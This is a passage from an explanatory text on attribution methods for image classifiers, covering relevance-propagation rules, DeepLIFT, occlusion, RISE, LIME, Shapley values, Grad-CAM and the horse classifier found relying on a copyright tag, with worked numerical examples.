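Bach and colleagues applied the basic rule to several fully connected MNIST networks. The smallest classified 98.25 per cent of the test digits correctly. When they used this network to compute relevance for the class "6" on an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance, and the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, received strongly negative relevance. The negative relevance was larger in total, so the score for "6" was below zero.

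The larger networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each. Bach and colleagues shifted the training images by up to four pixels and added noise so that these networks would rely on a digit's shape and not its exact position. They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, which let the gap in a 3 receive relevance but also moved the rule's implicit baseline from an empty page to mid-grey.

The maps differed little between networks with ReLUs and networks with a smooth activation function, but training time made more of a difference. When Bach and colleagues stopped training a ReLU network early, at about 97 per cent accuracy, positive and negative relevance covered larger areas than in one they trained to 99.2 per cent.

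Bach and colleagues tested whether negative relevance meant anything by computing the map of a 3 for the class "8" and reversing the most negative pixels first. The score for "3" fell sharply, and after enough reversals the networks classified the images as 8s. The same procedure worked less well for turning a 4 into a 9, producing a noisy blob on top of a stick and raising the score for "9" only moderately. Reversing pixels with relevance near zero lowered the score for the correct digit only slowly. Such pixel flipping later became a common way to score attribution maps. Bach and colleagues caution that digits favour their method somewhat, since networks learn the task well and probably use much the same strokes as people do.

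### Epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma

The basic rule can assign large positive and negative relevances that nearly cancel. If x₂ were 3.98 in the worked network, h₂ would receive 2 from x₁ and −1.99 from x₂, so its activation would be 0.01. Its relevance would be 0.02, but the rule would assign 4 of relevance to x₁ and −3.98 to x₂. A map made of many such pairs looks noisy.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

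R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j

The epsilon rule dampens units whose inputs nearly cancel. Suppose we use ε = 1 for the step from the hidden units to the inputs. Unit h₁ then passes back only 3/4 of its relevance, and h₂, whose inputs partly cancel, passes back only 1/2. The rest is lost, so the rule does not conserve relevance exactly.

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative inputs:

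R_i = Σ_j (α × z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β × z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) × R_j, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺_j is the sum of the positive amounts reaching unit j, and z⁻_j is the sum of the negative ones. (Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and let β be negative.) With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with both kinds of input passes back twice as much positive relevance as negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, it passes relevance back only to the inputs that contribute positive amounts.

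The gamma rule keeps all inputs in one sum but increases the positive weights:

R_i = Σ_j a_i(w_ij + γw⁺_ij) / Σ_k a_k(w_kj + γw⁺_kj) × R_j

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As the teaching site DevPath explains, negative contributions fade as γ grows. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and for very large γ it approaches the rule that uses positive inputs only.

The table gives the results for the worked network. In the alpha-beta row, units without negative inputs divide all their relevance among their positive inputs.

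| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 in the lower step | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1.5, β = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Positive inputs only | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The choice of rule also changes maps of photographs. Bach and colleagues applied several rules to a ready-made ImageNet network. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while ε = 100 gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gave mostly positive maps. Because that rule limits how much negative relevance can appear, a reader who saw only those maps could underestimate the evidence against the class in the image.

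### Conservation does not settle the answer

In this network, the basic rule and the positive-only rule both conserve the score of 5, but the basic rule gives x₂ a relevance of 0 and the positive-only rule gives it 2. If we set x₂ to 0, h₁ falls from 3 to 1 and h₂ rises from 1 to 2, so the score is still 5. The basic rule's value therefore matches what x₂ adds when x₁ is already present. If we instead set x₁ to 0 and keep x₂, the score is 2, so the positive-only rule's value matches what x₂ produces alone.

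Conservation is a very weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could divide the score equally among all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and the total would still be right. In the worked network, these methods would give 2.5 and 2.5, or 5 and 0. The second result matches that of the basic rule, even though the method ignores the network. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution to a choice that users of the method leave unstated. For relevance propagation, the rule used in each layer is such a choice, and a reader can't infer it from the fact that the relevances add up to the score.

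### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues wanted a reason to prefer some rules to others, and they looked for it in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a weighted sum. They choose a root point x̃, an input at which the score is zero, and write

f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at x̃

Each term is the relevance of one pixel. A good root point is the original image with the object removed and little else changed. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred.

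A single Taylor expansion works badly for a deep network because, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, few of the many root points are meaningful. Some lie just outside the range of natural images, where networks behave erratically, and others lie too far from the image to be informative about it. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit's relevance separately, as a function of the units just below it.

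Choosing a propagation rule amounts to choosing a root. In the worked network, the relevance of h₂ is 2 × ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), which equals 2 at (1, 2) and has derivatives 4 and −1 where the unit is on. If we take (0, 0) as the root, the terms are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × (−1) = −2, as in the basic rule. If we keep x₂ at 2 and lower x₁ until the unit switches off, the root is (0.5, 2) and the terms are 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0 × (−1) = 0, as in the positive-only rule. The root nearest to (1, 2), about (0.53, 2.12), gives 1.88 and 0.12. All three pairs add up to 2.

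Montavon and colleagues restrict the choice by requiring a root to be a possible input. This is also why different layers get different rules. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so in the upper layers they look for a root by lowering only the inputs with positive weights, and this gives the positive-only rule. Pixels have both a lowest value l and a highest value h, so the first layer gets a rule that uses both limits:

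R_i = Σ_j (z_ij − l × w⁺_ij − h × w⁻_ij) / (the same expression summed over all pixels) × R_j

Suppose blank is 0, full ink is 1, and a blank pixel has a weight of −2. The positive-only rule gives the pixel no relevance because z_ij is 0. In the pixel-range rule, the numerator is 0 − 0 − 1 × (−2) = 2, so the pixel receives relevance for being blank. The pixel-range rule can therefore assign relevance to the gap in a 3 without rescaling the pixels.

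The theory applies only if every relevance is zero or positive. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues' image of a 2 is hard to fit into this theory, because its upper arc counted against the class "6".

To test the method, Montavon and colleagues placed two MNIST digits side by side in an image of 28 by 56 pixels. One network had to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 if there was no digit to detect. Every method they tried put most of the relevance on the correct digit. But the squared gradient also marked the empty border, and a single Taylor expansion lost much of the total relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition with the pixel-range rule conserved the total and covered the whole digit, though the map was somewhat blurred. Adding a second layer of nonlinear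 units made the maps from the squared gradient and the single expansion noisy and incomplete, but changed the deep Taylor maps little.

This is good evidence that the method can distinguish a target from a distractor in a shallow network. But the network had only one output, so the test could not show whether the map would shift to the other digit for a different class.

### DeepLIFT: passing back differences

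*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which makes the baseline explicit. The network runs once on the image and once on a reference input, and the method records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then passes the difference in score back through the network. The pixels' contributions add up to that difference, as they do for Integrated Gradients.

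For each ReLU, the method divides the change in output by the change in input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this ratio a multiplier, and multipliers combine along a path as derivatives do. In the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x rises from a reference of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, although its gradient at x = 2 is 0. The multiplier for the whole path is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so a single backward pass assigns x a contribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full increase in f.

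This is the Rescale rule. With zeros as the reference, it gives 5 and 0 in the worked network, the same as the basic rule. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a weakness in it when positive and negative inputs cancel, and proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats the two groups separately. It averages the effect of adding each group before the other and after it. In h₂, the positive input of 2 raises the output by 2 if added first and by 1 if added second, an average of 1.5. The negative input of −1 has no effect if added first and lowers the output by 1 if added second, an average of −0.5. Multiplying these averages by 2 and adding the amounts from h₁ gives 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

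This result is a compromise between the results of the basic and positive-only rules. RevealCancel also divides the credit for min(x₁, x₂) equally between the inputs, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns it all to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues describe RevealCancel as an approximation to Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added.

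The answer still depends on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and they used an all-black image for MNIST. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, an extension that averages DeepLIFT over many references, much as expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients.

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" tests on MNIST whether an attribution method can find the pixels that distinguish an 8 from a 3 or a 6. It uses a convolutional network trained to 99.2 per cent accuracy. For each pixel, it subtracts the score for the target digit from the score for "8", then erases up to 157 pixels (20 per cent of the image) with the largest positive differences. Over 1,000 images, erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted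 the network's scores towards the target digit more than erasing those chosen by the other backward-pass methods, among which guided backpropagation did poorly.

Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made DeepLIFT worse, so its advantage probably came from treating positive and negative inputs separately, not from using a reference. The test also suits DeepLIFT's black reference, because erasing a pixel sets it to the reference value. The test can't show whether a method finds missing ink, since erasing can turn an 8 into a 3 but not the reverse.

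### Do the maps depend on the last layers?

The most serious objection to relevance propagation, made in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), is that the rules favouring positive inputs lose the information from the network's later layers, which decide between classes.

Repeatedly dividing relevance into positive shares makes the result depend less and less on where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the A below it and 30 per cent to the B below it, while unit B passes 40 per cent to A and 60 per cent to B. The A in the next layer down then receives 70 per cent of the relevance if it all starts at the top A, and 40 per cent if it all starts at the top B. This gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 9 after two layers and to about 0.2 after five. By then, A has about 57 per cent of the relevance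 wherever the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under mild conditions, so in a deep enough network the last layers can change the overall scale of the map but not its pattern.

Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed 150 per cent of its relevance to its own counterpart and −50 per cent to the other, the total would stay the same but the gap would double with every layer. This keeps the starting points distinct, but it can also turn small differences into noise.

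Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on two photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small network with six layers. With the positive-only rule, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on an image that contained both animals. Maps from the affected methods also hardly changed when they replaced the weights of later layers with random numbers. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 had the same problem. Larger values could avoid it but produced noisy maps. In the six-layer network, two random sets of relevances at the top led to practically the same pattern near the pixels, so the effect doesn't require a very deep network.

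The basic rule passed these tests, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT also passed, because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also failed. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most test images contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the chosen class still highlights the right object.

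Defenders of relevance propagation reply that the rule should vary by layer. In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a composite that uses the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers can then pass on evidence against a class, while the convolutional layers keep the map from becoming noisy. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported that the composite made the maps more sensitive to the class.

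Sixt and colleagues found that the composite helped only partly. In VGG-16, randomizing the later weights did change the maps, but mainly in how strongly each region lit up. The details within a region stayed the same, because mixing began again as soon as the alpha-beta rule took over. Such maps may be enough to tell which of two animals the network used, but not which strokes separate a 3 from an 8. In ResNet-50, the composite didn't solve the problem even for whole regions. This network averages each of its last feature maps over the whole image before the final layer, so the final layer can't direct relevance to one place rather than another.

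*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many maps from altered backward passes stay nearly the same when the weights are random, but interprets the maps as representing the input information that the network used rather than how much each input counted. It also notes that such methods have exposed classifiers that relied on spurious correlations. The two findings are compatible because a map can reveal that information from a copyright tag entered the decision even if its numbers are a poor measure of how much of the class score came from the tag.

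## What do masking, Shapley values and class activation maps show?

Masking methods hide some of the pixels and run the classifier again to find out which ones matter. They need only the network's output, not gradients or propagation rules, so they work on any classifier. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to check whether their network recognised the object or only its surroundings. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

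Suppose we apply occlusion to an image of an 8 whose class score is 6. We set the 4-by-4 patch in the top left corner to black and run the network. The corner was already black, so the score is still 6 and the drop is 0. We then move the patch one pixel to the right and repeat. When the patch covers part of the lower loop, the score might fall to 4.5, a drop of 1.5. After 25 × 25 = 625 runs, we give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that covered it.

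The gap in a 3 is already black, so a black patch doesn't change it and the gap scores 0, as it does in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. A grey patch adds faint ink there, so the gap can get a nonzero score. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values.

### When either of two pixels is enough

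Covering one patch at a time misses evidence that appears twice. Suppose the score is max(x₁, x₂) and both pixels are 1. Removing either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both get 0, even though the score depends only on them. The opposite happens in the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where removing either pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1. A larger patch can reveal the duplicated evidence if the two pixels lie side by side in a thick stroke, but not if the network can recognise an 8 from either of its loops.

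Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once. Their program fills a 7-by-7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. It then runs the network on the result, and repeats this with thousands of masks. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that kept it:

S(λ) ≈ 1/(N × E[M]) × Σ_k f(I ⊙ M_k) × M_k(λ)

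Here I is the image, f is the probability of the class, M_k(λ) is the value of mask k at pixel λ, N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5 in their experiments. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score is exactly this average only if one ignores the enlargement, which gives the masks values between 0 and 1. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can make a network's output change sharply.

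In the example of max(x₁, x₂), any mask that keeps the first or second pixel gives an output of 1, so both pixels score 1. But an irrelevant third pixel scores 0.75, because three quarters of all masks keep at least one of the first two. A RISE score therefore means little until we compare it with the average output.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the method on a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 had also detected a cow. The maps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and classified the black one as a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The method is slow because it needs 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps were still noisy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests coarser versions of the method for microscope slides,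 whose images are very large.

### Fitting a linear model to the masked images

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also hides random combinations of regions, but it fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and grey out a random selection of them. They record the network's output f(z) for each altered image z and choose the weights of a linear model g to minimise

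Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z′ lists which superpixels are visible and D is the distance between the altered image and the original x. Altered images close to the original count most. The program keeps only a few superpixels, ten in the experiment with photographs, and their weights are the explanation.

The weighting by distance can change the answer substantially. For max(x₁, x₂), there are four possible images: both pixels visible, only the first, only the second, or neither. If all four count equally, a linear model with a constant term gives each pixel a weight of 0.5. If each hidden pixel divides an image's influence by ten, both weights fall to 0.09, close to the zero that single occlusion gives. The user sets the width σ and therefore decides how much credit duplicated evidence receives.

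LIME works on text too, with words in place of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". They also note that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the decision, because the tint is everywhere. LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception photograph classifier.

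The division into superpixels also affects the map. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that the automatic division fails when objects are partly covered or the image is noisy, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. In an image of a digit, a program that groups similar pixels might put an entire stroke into one region, and the map could not then show which part of the stroke influenced the classifier.

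### Dividing the credit fairly

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint profit among players who contributed to it. For an image, the players are pixels or patches, and v(S) is the class score when only the patches in the set S are visible. With n patches, the value of patch i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

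where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what patch i adds when the patches in S are already visible. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those patches come before i. For max(x₁, x₂), whichever pixel comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the pixel that comes second adds 1, and each again gets one half.

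The Shapley values always add up to the full image's score minus the fully masked image's score. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that no other rule has this property and also gives interchangeable players equal values, gives zero to a player who never changes the result, and gives each player the sum of their separate values when two games are added together.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every possible set of visible patches. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit is its own patch, there are about 10²³⁶ sets. If we cut the digit into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, there are 65,536, which a computer can manage, but the patches are too large to separate strokes. With 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, there are over 500 trillion.

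We can instead sample random orders. We start with all 49 patches hidden, reveal them one by one in a random order, and record how much the score changes at each step. Each order takes 50 runs, so 200 orders take 10,000. With 200 orders, the estimate for each pixel in the max(x₁, x₂) example would typically be off by about 0.035.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of ways to approximate Shapley values. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, class it with occlusion, LIME and RISE as a method that measures the network's responses directly but needs many runs. Its general-purpose version samples sets of visible patches and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each set by

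(n − 1)/(C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must also match the scores of the full and the fully masked image exactly. With these weights, the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values if the program uses every set, and estimates of them if it uses a sample. Sets with almost everything visible get high weights, and so do sets with almost nothing visible, which LIME would nearly ignore.

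The table shows what each pixel receives in the two examples.

| Method | Either pixel is enough | Both pixels are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| RISE, minus the average output | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, all samples equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, a tenth of the weight per hidden pixel | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value solves the problem of the missing credit, but its map doesn't distinguish two strokes that duplicate each other from two strokes that count only together. Single occlusion does distinguish them, although it gets the totals wrong.

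### Which pixels are enough?

Another approach looks for a small set of pixels that produces the same decision without the rest. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the probability of the class above a chosen threshold when all other pixels have the average value of the training images. Either pixel alone is such a set for max(x₁, x₂), while the set for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) must contain both.

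The search starts with the full image. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the probability least, and repeats this until every pixel is masked. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. This takes about 308,000 runs of the classifier for an MNIST digit and about four billion for an ImageNet photograph, so for photographs Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose 100 pixels at a time.

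Carter and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. On average, a classifier needed less than 5 per cent of an image to reach 99 per cent confidence. Four people who saw 5 per cent subsets named the right class only 19 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of the image to reach 90 per cent confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to a person. Reliance on a copyright tag is different, because a person who saw the map could recognise the tag.

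They also report that ImageNet classifiers lose little accuracy when 90 per cent of each image is masked, though their supplement shows that the loss depends on the network. The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly.

| Network | Full images | Selected 10% of pixels | Random 10% | Retrained, selected 10% | Retrained, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
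| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Inception v3 lost little accuracy, but ResNet-50 lost 31 points, and training on masked images recovered only part of the loss. The retrained networks' accuracy on selected pixels may also be inflated. Those pixels were selected to support the original network's prediction, so their positions can carry information about the class that a new network can learn to use. The positions of random pixels carry no such information, yet networks trained on them still did well, so a random tenth of a photograph's pixels does contain a lot of information.

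A sufficient subset does not clearly show which pixels decided the classification of the full image. If the sky alone would produce the answer "traffic light", the lamps alone might produce it too, just as either pixel is enough for max(x₁, x₂). Carter and colleagues found that two search procedures gave quite different but valid subsets for the same CIFAR-10 network. The subsets are also specific to one trained network. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8 per cent of its own subsets, each containing 5 per cent of an image's pixels, but another ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent of them.

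### Learning the mask

A program can also learn a mask by gradient descent, as Fong and Vedaldi first did in 2017. In SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, each pixel gets a number between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). The program fills the replaced areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

(output for the mixed image − original output)² + 2 × (share of the image it may keep)

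averaged over small random changes such as shifts and crops. The blurred copy preserves the rough layout, and the distorted copy stops the mask from relying on colours and textures that would survive blurring.

When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pixels chosen by SEAMS and filled in the rest by interpolation, a transformer classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 74 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best competing method. However, SEAMS trains its masks to do what this test measures. Masks from repeated runs on one network overlapped by about 60 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area), while masks for a transformer and a convolutional network overlapped by only 13 per cent. The experiments used photographs and retinal images, not digits, and each map took up to 50 seconds. Trędowicz and colleagues warn that the chosen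 pixels are sufficient only together with the fill used for the rest of the image.

### Strokes that are not there

None of these masks can show that a missing stroke matters, because they only select from the pixels present. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) look for the smallest amount of existing ink that is enough for a digit's class, and the smallest amount of new ink that would change the class. They call the second a pertinent negative. It can show, for example, that a digit is classified as a 3 because it lacks a stroke that would make it an 8.

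Suppose the score for "3" is 5 − 2g and the score for "8" is 3 + 2g, where g is the amount of ink in the gap on the left. When the gap is empty, the scores are 5 and 3, so the classifier chooses "3". At g = 0.5 both scores are 4, and any more ink makes it choose "8". The program finds such changes by minimising the original class's lead plus a penalty on the amount of ink added. It can add ink only where the image is blank.

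The smallest change that alters a network's prediction is often a faint speckle that doesn't look like a pen stroke. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on an autoencoder, a second network that compresses images of digits and reconstructs them. It reconstructs ordinary digits well and strange ones badly, so the penalty steers the search toward additions that look like handwriting. This makes the explanation readable, but the shape of the strokes then comes partly from the autoencoder rather than the classifier.

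### What should fill the hole?

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training set. If the score falls, the hidden pixels may have mattered, or the network may be responding erratically to a strange image. Carter and colleagues' results suggest that the second effect can be very large. When shown only a random tenth of each image's pixels, Inception v3 classified fewer than 1 per cent of images correctly, but a copy trained on such images reached 64.5 per cent. Those pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed because it had never learned to use it in that form.

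Masking can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so the mask hides too little.

Even a plain colour needs care, because most programs rescale pixel values before they reach the network. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that multiplying the rescaled image by a mask amounts to choosing a baseline of zero on the new scale. If the rescaling subtracts the average of the training images, the masked area takes on that average colour instead of black. Carter and colleagues chose this value deliberately, as presumably the least informative. On MNIST it is a dark grey that matches neither the background nor the digit.

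*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls LIME's greyed images unrealistic and uses a generative network to fill the gaps with plausible content. The result then depends on what the network generates. If we hide the left side of an 8 and the network redraws the stroke, the score for 8 won't fall and the stroke will seem unimportant. If it leaves the space blank, we get an ordinary 3, and the fall in the score measures what separates an 8 from a 3. With digits, unlike most images, a black patch can have the same effect. No filling is neutral, so choosing one is like choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients.

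### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping avoids masked images altogether. It applies to networks that average each of their last feature maps over the whole image and compute the class scores as weighted sums of those averages. If A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions and w_k is the weight of map k for the class, then, leaving out the constant,

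S_c = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

We can add up the same products in a different order:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k × A_k(i, j)]

The expression in brackets is the class activation map. It has one number for each position, and the average of these numbers is the class score. Suppose there are two 2 by 2 feature maps. The first has a weight of 1 and the value 4 in the top left corner. The second has a weight of −1 and the value 2 in the bottom right corner. All other values are 0. The class activation map is then 4 in the top left, −2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the class score is the average of the four values, 0.5.

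Many networks have no such averaging step, so Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the weights with gradients in 2017. Their method, Grad-CAM, averages the derivative of the class score over all positions of each feature map and uses the result as the map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

If the network averages its feature maps, the derivative is w_k/Z at every position, and so is α_k. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map on a different scale, with negative values set to zero. In the example, the −2 becomes 0, so a reader can't tell that anything in the image counted against the class.

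In other networks, averaging the gradient can lose more information. The digit network from the EPFL course feeds its last feature maps into a fully connected layer with separate weights for every position. Suppose one of the maps responds to vertical strokes, which count for "3" on the right side of the digit and against it on the left. If the derivatives are +1 in the right half and −1 in the left, their average is 0. Grad-CAM would then ignore this feature map, although it helps the network tell a 3 from an 8.

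### One cell for sixteen pixels

The last feature maps of this network measure 7 by 7, and the digit image measures 28 by 28. Each cell of a Grad-CAM map therefore stands for a block of 4 by 4 pixels, about as wide as a thick stroke or wider. A cell at the edge of a stroke covers both ink and blank paper, and its value doesn't show which of them mattered. The value also depends on pixels outside the block, because two rounds of filtering and pooling draw on an area of 10 by 10 pixels, more than a third of the image's width. Programs usually enlarge the map's 49 values by smooth interpolation, which produces soft blobs that seem to follow the shape of the digit but add no information.

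In a 7-by-7 map of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is often fine enough to find a dog. Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer map, but the features there are simpler and less closely tied to the class.

Recent work still uses Grad-CAM. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a network whose last feature maps give the Grad-CAM maps for all classes without a backward pass, though masking methods gave better maps in their tests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to classifiers that inspect manufactured goods and uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. RISE uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so if Grad-CAM's maps are no more faithful than RISE's, using the network's internals has not improved faithfulness.

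Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used Grad-CAM to check that a classifier of 38 hand signs responds to the hand and not to the classroom behind it. They supported the maps with deletion and insertion scores and with a test that randomises the network's weights. Grad-CAM suits this purpose because a hand fills a large area, so even a coarse map can separate it from a wall. But some signs differ only in the bend of one finger, and the map may be too coarse to show whether the network used that finger.

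## How was a horse classifier found to be reading a copyright tag?

The best-known shortcut that an attribution map has exposed concerns photographs of horses. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not what people want the classifier to recognise. Here it was a small copyright tag in the corner of some of the photographs. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, reported it first, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested it further. (Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person.)

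The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type of image classifier that is not a neural network. Both papers compared it with a convolutional network, which did not rely on the tag.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images with labels for 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and sofas. One photograph can show several kinds, so the Fisher-vector classifier consists of 20 separate detectors, each giving a yes or no for one kind.

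The Fisher-vector classifier converts a photograph to greyscale and summarises the edges in thousands of small overlapping patches. It compares the summaries with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images and records how the patches differ from them on average. It does this separately for eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. This produces more than 300,000 numbers, and each detector's score is a weighted sum of them.

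The convolutional network had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers then trained it further on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection, and tested both classifiers on the 2007 test images.

They measured performance by average precision, which ranks all test images by their score for a class and is higher when the images that contain the class are nearer the top. In its simplest form, it takes the share of correct images in the ranking down to each correct image, then averages those shares. If a test set has three horse images and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. On horses, the Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45 per cent and the network 81.60. Averaged over all 20 classes, the gap was much wider, 59.99 against 72.12, so horses looked like one of the older method's successes.

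### From the map to the pasted tag

Relevance propagation also works on a Fisher-vector classifier. The score is a weighted sum of the 300,000 numbers, so it divides easily among them. The method passes these shares back to the image patches and spreads each patch's share evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps coarser than a network's.

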